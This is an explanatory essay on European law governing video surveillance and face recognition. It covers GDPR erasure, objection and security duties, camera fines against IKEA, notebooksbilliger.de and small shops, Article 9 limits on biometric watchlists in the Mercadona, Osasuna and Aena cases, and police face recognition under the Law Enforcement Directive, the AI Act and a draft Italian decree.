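Article 17 also lets people ask for erasure. The EDPB gives the example of a convenience store that uses a camera against vandalism. A passer-by asks the store to delete footage of him. Nobody damaged anything while he walked past, so the store has no further use for the recording and must delete it without undue delay. Blurring counts as erasure if nobody can reverse it.

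The right to object in Article 21 is hard to apply to cameras. It applies when the legal ground for filming is a legitimate interest or a public task, and lets people object for reasons related to their own situation. The controller must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh their interests, or needs the data for legal claims. According to the EDPB, an operator without compelling grounds may film identifiable people only if it can stop the camera immediately on request, or if it controls entry to an area that the public has no right to enter and gets people's approval before they go in. In practice, a shop on a public street can do neither. The EDPB's guidelines expressly leave open which grounds are compelling, apart from an example in which a company needs stored footage for an ongoing investigation into break-ins. Four burglaries might be enough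 for the bicycle shop, but its owner has no clear rule to rely on.

### Security and handing over footage

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. The EDPB's suggestions include encryption, locked rooms for the recorder, and monitors that customers cannot see from the reception desk. Each user should have to log in, and the system should record what users do for regular review. If staff share a password, no one can tell from the log who watched a colleague or copied a clip.

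According to Brownpipe, a data-protection website, Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD) found that six technical staff at a school shared one login and that the camera system kept no record of access. The school also stored footage for 57 days, although long holidays could justify only 30. The CNPD gave the school three months to introduce individual accounts and access logs, shorten the storage period, narrow the cameras' view and improve the signs.

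The operator should also decide in advance who may release footage to the police, check who is asking and on what legal basis, and hand over only the relevant part. The GDPR still applies to the operator when it helps the police. A Bavarian court confirmed this for an apartment owners' association that gave recordings to investigators, in a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2026), the state's legal database.

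Private requests for footage are riskier. A car park operator may send its lawyer a recording of a damaged barrier if it installed the camera to help settle damage claims, but it may not publish the clip for amusement. *Sole Trader*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, reports that Italy's data protection authority fined a pizzeria owner €1,500 in February 2026. He had filmed beyond his property without notifying the people his cameras recorded, and when the cameras captured a traffic accident, he gave the footage to one of the parties.

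### Complaints, orders and compensation

Most enforcement begins with a complaint. A person who objects to a camera can complain to the supervisory authority for free, and can go to court if the authority does not deal with the complaint. The authority must examine the complaint, but the complainant cannot dictate the result. One man sued the Bavarian authority to make it act on his complaint about a company's cameras, and lost because the court found no breach of the GDPR (Gesetze Bayern).

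Authorities can order changes without imposing a fine. After a person in need of care fell at home, their legal representative installed cameras there so that help could come quickly in an emergency. A carer complained that the cameras filmed her at work. In February 2025 the DSB ordered that the cameras must not record while carers were working, since the carers could then watch over the person themselves. The cameras could still record at other times.

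Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for material and non-material damage. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the CJEU held that a claimant must show damage as well as a breach of the GDPR, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Someone who walked past a badly aimed camera once will usually have little to claim. In the IKEA case, the court found no material damage and only minor non-material damage, although the cameras had recorded a busy public area. For ordinary cameras, the threat of a fine probably matters more than the threat of a compensation claim.

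### What fines amount to

Article 83 of the GDPR sets two limits on fines, each a fixed sum or a share of an undertaking's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, the rules on legal grounds or people's rights, including missing signs and excessive storage. For failures in record-keeping, security or impact assessments, it is €10 million or 2%. If a subsidiary breaks the rules, the percentage is calculated on the turnover of the whole group.

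Liebel and Pfisterer (2025), in *When the camera sees too much*, work out the ceiling for IKEA:

4% × €44.3 billion ≈ €1.77 billion

For a bicycle shop with an annual turnover of €400,000, 4% would be only €16,000, so the maximum fine is the higher figure of €20 million, which is 50 times that turnover. The maximum does not indicate the likely fine. Every fine must be proportionate, effective and dissuasive, and authorities consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the degree of fault and the controller's cooperation.

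IKEA's actual fine was €1.5 million, or about 0.003% of group turnover. After an anonymous complaint, the DSB found 30 violations involving nine of the 133 cameras at the Vienna store. Austria's Federal Administrative Court confirmed 28 of them in July 2025. The cameras covered a tram stop and an underground exit, and one filmed recognisable customers typing their PINs. The masks that should have hidden these areas were missing, and nobody at IKEA had noticed. heise reports that the store took almost eight weeks to install them after the authority asked for an explanation, although the job needed only an hour by remote access.

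IKEA appealed. In the press release *IKEA geht gegen ein BVwG-Urteil zum Thema Datenschutz in Revision* (2025), IKEA Österreich argued that the cameras were too far away to make anyone identifiable, that nobody had watched the footage before its deletion after 72 hours, and that the fine was disproportionate. If nobody was identifiable, the GDPR would not apply to the footage. The second argument is weaker, because prompt deletion does not justify filming an underground exit.

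In 2020 the data protection authority in the German state of Lower Saxony fined the electronics retailer notebooksbilliger.de about €10.4 million, and the company sued to reduce the fine. According to heise's *notebooksbilliger.de sues to reduce GDPR fine*, 81 cameras covered sales rooms, workrooms and an outdoor area that staff used for breaks. Seven more filmed publicly accessible ground outside, and the company kept some recordings for 60 days. Courts later convicted four former employees of gang theft involving 96 laptops and 18 smartphones, but that did not justify watching everyone else to this extent.

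The authority had taken 4% of the company's €735.8 million turnover, or €29.4 million, and imposed about a third of that. In 2024 the regional court in Hanover considered the breach minor, which reduced the upper limit to €2.9 million under newer EDPB guidelines. The court then lowered this to €2.2 million because the company's profit margin was only 1.8%, and imposed about a third of it, €700,000. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Celle raised the fine to €900,000, still less than a tenth of the original, and rejected the lower court's view that the newness of the GDPR called for leniency.

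Fines for small businesses are much lower. On the day it fined the pizzeria owner, Italy's authority fined another sole trader €1,000 for not putting up the required signs, according to Enforcement Tracker. In Austria, a shop owner had to pay €1,500 in October 2025 for failings that included filming the public area in front of her shop, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Shop Owner*.

Cameras account for a good part of the authorities' work. In France, 16 of the CNIL's 83 sanctions in 2025 concerned workplace cameras, with fines from €5,000 to €100,000, according to L&E Global's *One in Five French Data Privacy Sanctions in 2025 Tied to Workplace* (2026). In Austria, 666 of about 1,800 tips that the DSB screened in 2025 concerned video recordings. It dropped 289, answered 254 with a letter explaining the law to the operator, and passed on the remaining 123 for formal proceedings. These figures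 do not show what share of cameras break the rules, since people report only the cameras that bother them. An older check of British sites by the security company Clearway came closer to an audit, but IFSEC Global gives no counts from it, and Clearway had a commercial interest in finding faults. The reported faults are still believable, and include monitors in public view, untrained staff, and default passwords left unchanged or written down next to the equipment.

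### The burden on small operators

Small operators can reasonably complain that these rules suit organisations with a legal department. A pizzeria owner who installs a camera because somebody broke his window has to weigh his interests against those of passers-by, write a notice, answer requests within a month and perhaps blur a stranger's face in a video. Even a small fine can be a heavy burden for a small business. A fine of €1,500 would be almost 0.4% of the bicycle shop's annual turnover, more than 100 times the share that IKEA had to pay.

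Regulators reply that the duties shrink with the risk, and offer short instructions. The EDPB's summary from April 2026 reduces its guidelines to a seven-point checklist, from defining the purpose to disclosing footage responsibly. The British authority, the ICO, has a similar checklist for small organisations that covers signs and secure storage. Enforcement is often mild. The DSB's letters avoid formal proceedings, and the authority has said that it opens inquiries on its own initiative only when it concretely suspects a serious breach (DSB newsletter). Since 2022, France has had a simplified procedure for easy cases, with fines of at most €20,000 (JD Supra, *Navigating New CNIL Sanctions*). The CNIL does not publish these decisions, which spares small businesses embarrassment but leaves other shopkeepers without examples to learn from.

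The reply is mostly convincing for a single camera. The bicycle shop's owner can write down the purpose, mask the street, set automatic deletion, change the password and put up a sign in an afternoon, and those steps would have prevented most of the failings in the small Italian and Austrian cases. IKEA and notebooksbilliger.de had far greater resources and still failed over equally basic matters such as masks and storage periods. Checklists help less where the law is vague. An owner cannot use them to work out how much pavement a camera may film, when a system becomes "large scale", or whether four burglaries outweigh a neighbour's objection, and small operators are the least able to pay for advice on these questions.

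## When footage becomes biometric data

Suppose the bicycle shop's camera has recorded two burglars' faces, and the recorder can send an alert if either returns. Turning on that function changes the legal position, even though the camera films the same view at the same hours. The four burglaries gave the owner a legitimate interest in filming the shopfront, but that interest does not allow the owner to search the faces of everyone who walks past. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify people unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them.

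### From a picture to a template

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The article gives facial images as an example, but under Recital 51 a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that make unique identification or authentication possible.

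Article 9(1) adds a test of purpose. Biometric data that the controller uses to identify a person uniquely are specially protected, as are data on health, religion and political opinions. The EDPB combines the two articles into three criteria: the data must concern a bodily or behavioural trait, come from technical processing that measures the trait, and be used for unique identification. The bicycle shop's ordinary recordings meet only the first. If the owner watches them and recognises a neighbour, the neighbour is identified without any technical measurement of the face. A template that software compares with a watchlist meets all three criteria.

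The EDPB illustrates the purpose test with shops that tailor their advertising. One shop's software estimates a customer's age and sex and picks an advertisement to match. It makes no template for telling one customer from another, so Article 9 does not apply. Another shop stores templates so that its system can recognise the same customer at other screens in the building and continue the campaign. Article 9 applies to that system from the start, even if the shop never learns the customer's name, because recognising someone as the person who came in earlier singles them out. A customer would have trouble telling the two shops apart, since their systems may differ only in software.

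Article 9 can also cover ordinary footage, even if no one measures faces, when the operator uses it to deduce something sensitive. According to the EDPB, a recording of a person in a wheelchair is not in itself health data, but a hospital camera that monitors a patient's condition does collect health data. An employer is not allowed to go through footage of a demonstration to find out who was on strike.

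Authorities disagreed for some years about whether verification, a one-to-one check, falls under Article 9. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, said in 2020 that it generally did not, though it called the question complex and open to interpretation. In a 2022 opinion, the AEPD acknowledged that the EDPB's draft guidelines for police took the opposite view, and that it would have to change its own position if the EDPB adopted them. The EDPB adopted them in 2023 and now treats both verification and identification as uses of specially protected data. A gate that only compares travellers with their own stored templates therefore also needs an exception.

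### Why every passer-by needs an exception

A watchlist search processes the face of everyone who comes in, whereas verification involves someone who has come to the gate to prove an identity. In a supermarket with 3,000 customers a day and a watchlist of 20 people, the software computes a template of each customer's face, compares it with the 20 on the list and deletes it if no score reaches the threshold. It has to process every customer this way because comparing templates is its only means of telling who is on the list. That makes 3,000 templates and 60,000 comparisons a day. If one listed person comes in, the other 2,999 templates belong to people the shop had no reason to look for, and the shop needs an Article 9 exception for each of them as well as for the listed person.

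The EDPB considers a face recognition system unlawful if it captures visitors who have not agreed to it, even if it deletes their templates within the shortest possible time. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hotel wants its cameras to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have all given explicit consent, but the system is still unlawful unless every other guest it scans has too.

Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer (2022), in *Límites y garantías constitucionales frente a la identificación biométrica*, warn that operators may plan for the people on a watchlist without considering their legal basis for processing everyone else's data. Operators need a legal basis for both groups, and the people not on the watchlist are by far the larger group.

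### Consent, public interest and legal claims

An operator needs both a legal ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. The EDPB expects private operators to rely on explicit consent for the exception in most cases. Consent can work where people want the system to recognise them. A concert hall can offer one entrance with face recognition and another where staff scan tickets, as long as the cameras at the first do not capture people using the second. In an office building, the system can stay inactive until an employee presses a button. Anyone who refuses must have another way in at no extra cost. The EDPB waives this requirement in the rare case where biometric processing is itself the service, as in a museum exhibition that demonstrates face recognition.

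Consent does not help a shop that wants to use face recognition to find thieves. If the shop offers a second entrance without face recognition, thieves would use that one. If there is only one entrance, customers can refuse only by shopping elsewhere, and the EDPB does not allow a controller to make access to its services depend on accepting biometric processing. The shop also cannot rely on the Article 9 exception for data that people have manifestly made public, because the EDPB says that entering a camera's range does not show an intention to make that data public.

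Article 9(2)(g) permits processing that is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law. That law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain suitable, specific safeguards. Without such a law, a shop cannot rely on this exception, however heavy its losses. The AEPD points out that the 1995 directive let supervisory authorities create such exceptions, while the GDPR does not. In earlier reports on face recognition in private security cameras, online examinations and remote identity checks for electronic certificates, it concluded each time that no Spanish law met the requirements.

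A vague law would not be enough either. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer describe a 2019 judgment in which Spain's Constitutional Court rejected a provision that let political parties collect people's political opinions. The provision relied on the public interest without specifying what that interest was.

The exception in Article 9(2)(f) covers processing that is necessary to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. It might cover a shop that compares a still from a burglary with a photograph of one suspect in order to sue for the damage. A permanent watchlist is much harder to justify under this exception. Even if the supermarket has claims against the 20 people on its list, it has none against the other 2,999 customers, and scanning them every day does little to prove who committed a past theft.

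### Mercadona's 48 supermarkets

The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona had stronger reasons for a watchlist than most shops. *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR*, a note by the American law firm Hunton, describes a system that ran in 48 shops for several months. It looked for people who had been convicted over incidents in a shop or who were under restraining orders for assaulting an employee. To find them, it scanned everyone who came in, including children and employees. Mercadona said it stored no information about other customers and deleted the footage after 0.3 seconds, according to ITPro's *Supermarket chain faces GDPR probe over facial recognition system*.

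Mercadona had asked the criminal courts to authorise the system. As Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer recount, a court in Barcelona refused, and a higher court dismissed the appeal in February 2021. The company still argued that it was acting in the public interest, because Article 118 of the Spanish constitution obliges everyone to help carry out court decisions.

The AEPD rejected this in July 2021. It found that no exception in Article 9 applied and that the system failed the tests of necessity, proportionality, data minimisation, transparency and privacy by design. The impact assessment was incomplete because it ignored the risks to employees. The AEPD set the fine at €3.15 million and reduced it by a fifth, to €2.52 million, because Mercadona paid voluntarily.

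Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer agree that a private company cannot give itself a public task, but they hold the AEPD partly responsible for the confusion. Its guidance used the public interest as the legal basis for ordinary private security cameras, although a shop that protects its stock is pursuing its own interest. They think legitimate interest would have been easier to defend. That might have given Mercadona a better argument under Article 6, but it would still have had no exception under Article 9. They also argue that courts, rather than an administrative authority, should weigh fundamental rights against each other. They observe that companies often prefer to pay fines early rather than sue, so few judges get to test the authority's reasoning.

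### Stadiums and airports

Later Spanish cases concerned schemes for checking ticket holders and passengers, where the operator could more plausibly claim consent. Osasuna, a football club in Pamplona, installed face recognition at its stadium entrances in 2022. About 2,000 people, roughly a quarter of the season-ticket holders, used it in the 2023/24 season, according to ID Tech Wire's *Spanish Football Club Fined €200,000 Over Stadium Facial Recognition System*. In December 2024 the AEPD fined the club €200,000, banned the system and ordered it to delete the data. StadiumDB's *Spain* (2025) reports that Osasuna went to court instead of paying. Burgos, a second-division club that had used fingerprints, had received the same fine in April 2024 and cut it to €120,000 by admitting the breach.

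The national league, LaLiga, received a €1 million fine in the same month as Osasuna. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *LIGA NACIONAL DE FÚTBOL PROFESIONAL*, it had introduced biometric entry checks without first doing an impact assessment. LaLiga disputes the fine. Biometric Update's *LaLiga disputes €1M fine from AEPD over stadium biometrics* traces the checks to the 2015/16 season, when they were part of a public campaign against violence and racism in the stands.

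The largest of these cases concerns Aena, which operates Spain's airports. Its face recognition pilot let passengers through checkpoints without showing documents. In November 2025 the AEPD fined it €10,043,002, which the law firm CMS lists as the highest GDPR fine in Spain so far. The AEPD found that Aena's impact assessment had not shown the system to be necessary and proportionate. The AEPD had suggested reading contactless identity cards instead. PPC Land's *Spain's AENA receives €1.8 million fine for airport facial recognition failures* reports that Aena conceded the cards would identify passengers equally well but rejected the idea. The article's headline gives a much lower fine than other reports do.

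Aena maintains that passengers took part voluntarily and gave informed consent. It had stopped the project in June 2024 and deleted the data. The Spanish Eye's *Spain suspends biometric processing inside all major airports* (2025) says that Aena cannot resume the processing until it completes an assessment that satisfies Article 35. Ara's *Record fine levied against Aena for facial recognition at El Prat airport* reports that the company considers the fine disproportionate and will challenge it in court.

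Aena's defence runs into a rule that the EDPB had restated in May 2024, in the EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024). Processing must be necessary and proportionate even when passengers have explicitly consented to it. The French authority had asked for the opinion because airports were testing several different designs for security checks, baggage drop, boarding and lounges. The EDPB compared four ways of storing the templates:

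| Where the template is kept | Who controls access to it | Comparison | Storage period | EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the passenger, for example on a phone | Passenger | One-to-one | Airport deletes its data shortly after the match | Can comply |
| Encrypted in an airport database | Passenger, who alone holds the key | One-to-one | Possibly a year after the last flight, or until the passport expires | Can comply if the airport justifies the period |
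| Encrypted in an airport database | Airport | One-to-many | Typically 48 hours | Cannot comply |
| Encrypted in the cloud | Airline or its provider | One-to-many | Possibly as long as the customer has an account | Cannot comply |

Control over the template mattered more to the EDPB than the length of storage. A database that keeps templates for a year can pass if only the passengers can unlock them, but one to which the airport holds the keys fails even if the airport empties it after 48 hours. If attackers break into a database that the airport can unlock, they may get every passenger's template at once and could use them to identify people elsewhere. Passengers cannot change their faces as they would change a password. The EDPB thought shorter queues did not outweigh this risk, especially since less intrusive designs could shorten them too.

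Even the two acceptable designs come with conditions. Passengers must be able to refuse without significantly longer delays, and airports must not reward those who accept. Cameras must not scan people who have not agreed, which may require separate lanes. Airports should not introduce a face check at a point where the law does not require staff to check identity, because the check would collect data that nobody needed before.

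The opinion covers only passenger flow at airports, and the EDPB did not decide whether the consent would be valid. Its reasoning still counts against shop watchlists. A shop that searches for thieves keeps the templates in a database under its own control, as the airport does in the third row, and the people in the database never enrolled.

Spain has since become somewhat more flexible about access control. On 3 December 2026 the AEPD (2026) published a new guide to biometric entry systems. According to El Derecho's *La AEPD publica una nueva guía sobre el tratamiento de datos biométricos* (2026), a biometric system is no longer considered unnecessary just because a card or code exists. The controller must check and document whether a less intrusive alternative would work equally well. Explicit consent can be valid if people have a real alternative, which need not be identical. On this reading,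 a stadium or office may be able to justify a biometric entrance. The change does little to help an operator like Aena, which accepted that contactless cards would identify passengers equally well.

### Shop watchlists in Britain

British shops use the kind of watchlist that Mercadona had to give up. Facewatch sells retailers a system that scans people's faces as they enter a shop and sends an alert when it recognises a "subject of interest". The British regulator, the ICO (2023), examined the system and accepted that a shop can have a legitimate interest in using facial images to detect and prevent crime, but said that the benefits must always be balanced against people's privacy rights.

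The ICO applies the UK GDPR, which Britain kept after leaving the EU and which has the same Article 9. The result differs partly because of national legislation. The ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* explains that five of the ten exceptions need a basis in UK law, and that Schedule 1 to the Data Protection Act 2018 adds conditions for them. One condition covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts, where asking for consent would defeat the purpose and the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A British retailer can therefore point to the kind of statute that the AEPD looked for in Spain and did not find, but it must still show that its own system is necessary.

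Sources disagree on how far the ICO approved of Facewatch. Police Professional's *Facewatch facial recognition system fully compliant with data protection legislation, says ICO* presented the outcome as full clearance for retailers. Big Brother Watch objected that the company had misrepresented the ICO's conclusions, according to Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash*. The ICO's own statement supports a narrower reading, since the balance may favour one system but not another with a longer list or weaker safeguards.

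In April 2025 the ICO repeated that retailers have a legitimate interest in using face recognition against crimes such as shoplifting. Biometric Update's *Privacy regulators weigh in as retailers turn to FRT to fight shoplifting* quotes it as saying that the law "both recognizes and allows businesses to benefit from this technology", and as reminding every organisation to consider carefully before using it. The supermarket chain Asda was then testing live face recognition in five shops in Greater Manchester. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* reports that Big Brother Watch considered the trial unlawful and asked the ICO in May to investigate and stop it.

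### The retailer's case for an exception

A retailer could make a better case than Mercadona did. When a court has ordered a man to stay away from a shop because he attacked a cashier, the order protects her only if somebody notices him at the door. An ordinary camera will record another attack but will not warn her, and a guard who has never met him may not recognise him. The guard already looks at every customer who comes in, and nobody thinks this requires their consent. Software does the same job and, in less than a second, deletes the template of each innocent customer's face without anyone having seen it. An exception that depends on consent is useless here, because the attacker could refuse and the cashier would not be warned.

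The retailer can also offer safeguards, such as listing only people under a court order and having an employee compare the pictures before anyone acts. Facewatch says its system reduces theft by at least 35% in the first year.

Regulators reply that Article 9 protects people against a kind of processing, however brief. A guard does not measure faces and can remember only a limited number of them. A chain with software can check every customer in 48 shops against the same list, and can easily lengthen the list. Mistakes also affect customers. Simón Castellano and Dorado Ferrer ask where a person wrongly flagged at Mercadona should have complained, since the supermarket ran the search but left the police to act on the result. On necessity, they argue that less harmful ways of protecting the shops were conceivable. The 35% figure does not refute this, because it comes from the seller and does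 not show what more guards would have achieved.

The comparison with the guard is still a serious argument, and the harm to other customers does not obviously outweigh the benefit of a short list of violent offenders. But it is an argument for passing a law. Article 9(2)(g) allows a parliament to permit such lists, say who may be on them and require safeguards, and Britain has legislated for this purpose in general terms. Where no such law exists, a shop cannot substitute its own impact assessment. The AEPD makes a related point about access control in its new guide, saying that consent is not enough in some sectors and that the legislature should create precise permissions.

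### The proposed exception for verification

The Digital Omnibus, which EU lawmakers are still negotiating, would not fill that gap. The Commission proposed adding an exception to Article 9 for processing necessary to confirm a person's identity, provided that person alone controls the biometric data or the means needed for verification. This closely matches the first two designs in the EDPB's airport opinion. Under the proposal, a gym could compare a member's face with a template on the member's phone, or with an encrypted template that only the member can unlock, without relying on explicit consent under Article 9. It would still need a legal ground under Article 6 and would have to show that the check was necessary.

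A shop's watchlist falls outside the proposal for two reasons. The shop searches a list to find out whether customers are on it, rather than confirming an identity they have claimed. It also controls all the templates, both those on the list and those it computes at the door. Describing a search of 20 faces as 20 separate one-to-one checks would therefore not bring it within the proposal. Nor would cutting the list to two burglars, because the bicycle shop's owner would still hold their templates and have to make one of every passer-by.

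## Police face recognition in Europe and the AI Act

The bicycle shop's owner may not search passing faces for the two burglars, but can give the recording to the police. Detectives who compare the burglars' faces with photographs from earlier arrests follow the Law Enforcement Directive instead of the GDPR. If they aimed a live face recognition camera at the street to wait for the pair to return, they would also come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since February 2025 the act has banned such live searches except for certain serious purposes, which do not include catching burglars.

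### Strict necessity

The EU gave the police separate rules because parts of the GDPR would obstruct their work. A detective cannot ask suspects for consent or let them read the file on request, so the Law Enforcement Directive allows member states to limit what people learn about an investigation. But any police use of personal data must be necessary for a policing task and have a basis in EU or national law.

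Article 10 of the directive sets a higher standard for biometric data used to identify someone. The use must be strictly necessary and come with appropriate safeguards. EU or national law must also authorise it, unless it protects someone's vital interests or the person has manifestly made the data public.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2023) read "strictly necessary" as indispensable, so a search that merely saves officers time does not qualify. They also read the exception for public data narrowly, so posting a holiday photograph does not make public the template that software can compute from it. Most police searches therefore need a law that authorises them. According to law.co.il's *EDPB Publishes Final Guidance on Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, the legislature itself must authorise the police to process such data. A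 statute that only repeats Article 10 would be too vague, because people could not tell from it whom the police may search for and when.

The EDPB also applied the test to hypothetical cases. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reports that automated border control and a search for abducted children passed, while a database of images scraped from the internet and the use of face recognition to investigate a riot failed. The number of uninvolved people whose faces are processed explains much of the difference. A border gate compares each traveller only with their own passport, while a riot investigation may process the face of everyone who was in the area. A search for the two burglars among arrest photographs has a fair chance of passing because it starts from a crime and two particular faces, but national law still has to allow it.

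### A lone protester in the Moscow underground

Police in the EU and Britain must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, first ruled on police face recognition in a Russian case.

In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin demonstrated alone in the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. The police came across pictures of him on a public Telegram channel while monitoring the internet. According to his account, as summarised in inimoigustegiid.ee's *Glukhin v. Russia*, the police used face recognition to identify him from screenshots, collected recordings from stations he had passed through, and several days later used live recognition to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of the demonstration.

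The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. The court's *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023) calls the processing of his personal data "particularly intrusive", given that the protest was peaceful and endangered nobody. According to the headnote of the court's *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), states that use face recognition need detailed rules on when and how the police may use it, and strong safeguards against abuse, above all when the search is live.

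Cocito (2024) points out that in *Glukhin v. Russia* the European Court of Human Rights did not declare face recognition incompatible with fundamental rights. The case was also easy, because the offence was trivial and Russian law hardly limited the police. The judgment leaves open how the court would rule on a well-regulated search for a murderer.

### The ban on live searches

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets requirements for a larger group that it calls high-risk, and leaves most others largely unregulated. Article 5(1)(h) bans "real-time remote biometric identification" for law enforcement in places open to the public, including privately owned ones such as shops and stadiums. "Real-time" includes short delays, so the police cannot avoid the ban by delaying the video for a few minutes. The ban covers only the use of such systems, and companies may still sell them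 (WilmerHale, *Prohibited AI Practices*, 2024).

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces the text, which has three groups of exceptions. A live search is lawful only so far as it is strictly necessary for one of these aims:

1. to find particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to find missing people;
2. to prevent a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
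3. to find or identify someone suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years.

Annex II lists 16 kinds of offence, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping, armed robbery, drug trafficking, environmental crime and membership of an organisation involved in any of the other listed offences. It does not include ordinary theft or burglary.

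The exceptions do not by themselves entitle any police force to search. The following steps have to come first:

1. The member state passes a law that permits live searches and says who may request them, for which of the three aims and under whose supervision. It may be stricter than the AI Act but not looser, and the state must notify the European Commission of it within 30 days.
2. The police force assesses the effect on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database.
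3. A court, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions bind the police, authorises the particular use. National law has to limit such uses in time, place and the people they target.

Police must also report each use to the data-protection authority and to the authority that supervises AI products. In an urgent case, they may start before registration or authorisation, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. A decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone may never be based solely on a match, so an officer has to check the match.

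Suppose a man robs a jeweller at gunpoint and a camera records his face. If national law allows live face recognition in searches for armed robbers, the police can ask a judge for permission to use it at the main railway station for a week. They may use the software only to confirm the identity of the person they are targeting. They may not add suspects in a bicycle shop burglary to the watchlist, even though the camera is already running.

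The ban does not bind every member state equally. Its legal basis is the EU treaty's article on data protection, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Denmark has opted out of rules based on that article where they concern police work, and Ireland is bound by them only where it has joined the related EU rules on police cooperation.

### Searching recordings afterwards

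The AI Act treats retrospective searches as high-risk but does not ban them. Article 26(10) sets a rule for police who search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person:

| | Live search | Retrospective search |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Banned, with exceptions | High-risk |
| Offences | 16 listed kinds, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises it | A court or an independent authority | A court, or an authority whose decisions a court can review |
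| When | Before the search; in urgent cases the request must follow within 24 hours | Before the search or within 48 hours |
| Without authorisation | Never, beyond the urgent start | The first identification of a possible suspect |
| In application | Since 2 February 2025 | From 2 December 2027 |

The exemption for a first identification covers the typical retrospective search, in which a detective has a still of an unknown burglar and wants a name. This search needs no authorisation under the AI Act, provided that objective and verifiable facts link the person in the picture to the offence. Police do need authorisation once they have a suspect and want to trace that person through, say, a month of recordings from every station in the city. They may not use retrospective recognition in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, a threat of one or a missing person.

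The last row of the table reflects a postponement. High-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July and moved the date for law enforcement systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, stresses that the amendment rolled back none of the existing bans. But the delay does apply to the rule on retrospective searches, which is a high-risk duty. Until December 2027, only the Law Enforcement Directive and national law limit these searches. Antigone, an Italian prisoners' rights group, argues that the delay makes it more important for national lawmakers not to create further loopholes.

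### Scraped faces, guessed traits and private systems

Other bans in the AI Act apply to companies as well as the police. Nobody may use AI to build or enlarge a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or surveillance footage. The act also bans the use of biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A camera system used to infer which passers-by are Muslim is therefore illegal whoever runs it. This ban does not cover software that only estimates age. It also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, including by the police, who might sort suspects' photographs by hair or eye colour.

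The Commission's first proposal contained neither of these bans. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, credits data-protection bodies and campaign groups with an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the negotiations, which ended with more bans than the Commission had planned. The Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #28*, two days after the bans began to apply.

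The AI Act's ban on live searches covers only the police and those who act for them. It does not apply to a supermarket that searches for known thieves on its own behalf, but it would apply if the police asked the supermarket to run their watchlist. The supermarket's own system counts as high-risk, as do other private systems that identify people at a distance, software that infers protected characteristics from biometric data, and software that reads emotions where the act does not ban this. Systems used only to confirm that people are who they claim to be are exempt.

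High-risk status under the AI Act does not make a system lawful, because Article 9 of the GDPR still applies. Mercadona's watchlist would therefore be unlawful today for the same reason as in 2021. Where national law allows a shop to run such a watchlist, the AI Act will add safeguards from December 2027, including a requirement that two people separately confirm a match before the shop acts on it.

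### Italy's decree

Italy has legislated to use the exceptions. The Italian government's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026) contains a draft decree that the cabinet first approved on 10 June. In *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, Vinciguerra (2026) recounts that the cabinet adopted a changed version in August after objections from Brussels and a quarrel within the governing coalition. The new version rules out a permanent biometric archive and gives the data-protection authority, the Garante, a stronger role.

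Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* describes Article 8 of that version. Police may use live recognition to prevent specific threats and to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. A senior officer, such as a provincial commander of the Carabinieri, requests authorisation from the public prosecutor in the district capital. The authorisation must name the area and the people sought. It lasts at most 15 days, and the prosecutor can extend it by 15 more with written reasons. The police must build a separate database for each purpose rather than keep one general watchlist.

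il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that the August version requires a double check by prosecutor and judge, although Il Sole 24 Ore describes the decision under Article 8 as the prosecutor's.

If the police search without authorisation, they must switch the system off and delete everything, "without prejudice to data lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The Garante had warned in July that this exception was too vague and asked for a law defining when police may keep such data, but the government did not define it. The wording follows Recital 35 of the AI Act, which also exempts from deletion material that the police lawfully acquired under another law. But if the same camera also makes ordinary security recordings, the exception could let a force delete the unauthorised matches, keep the recording and search it retrospectively.

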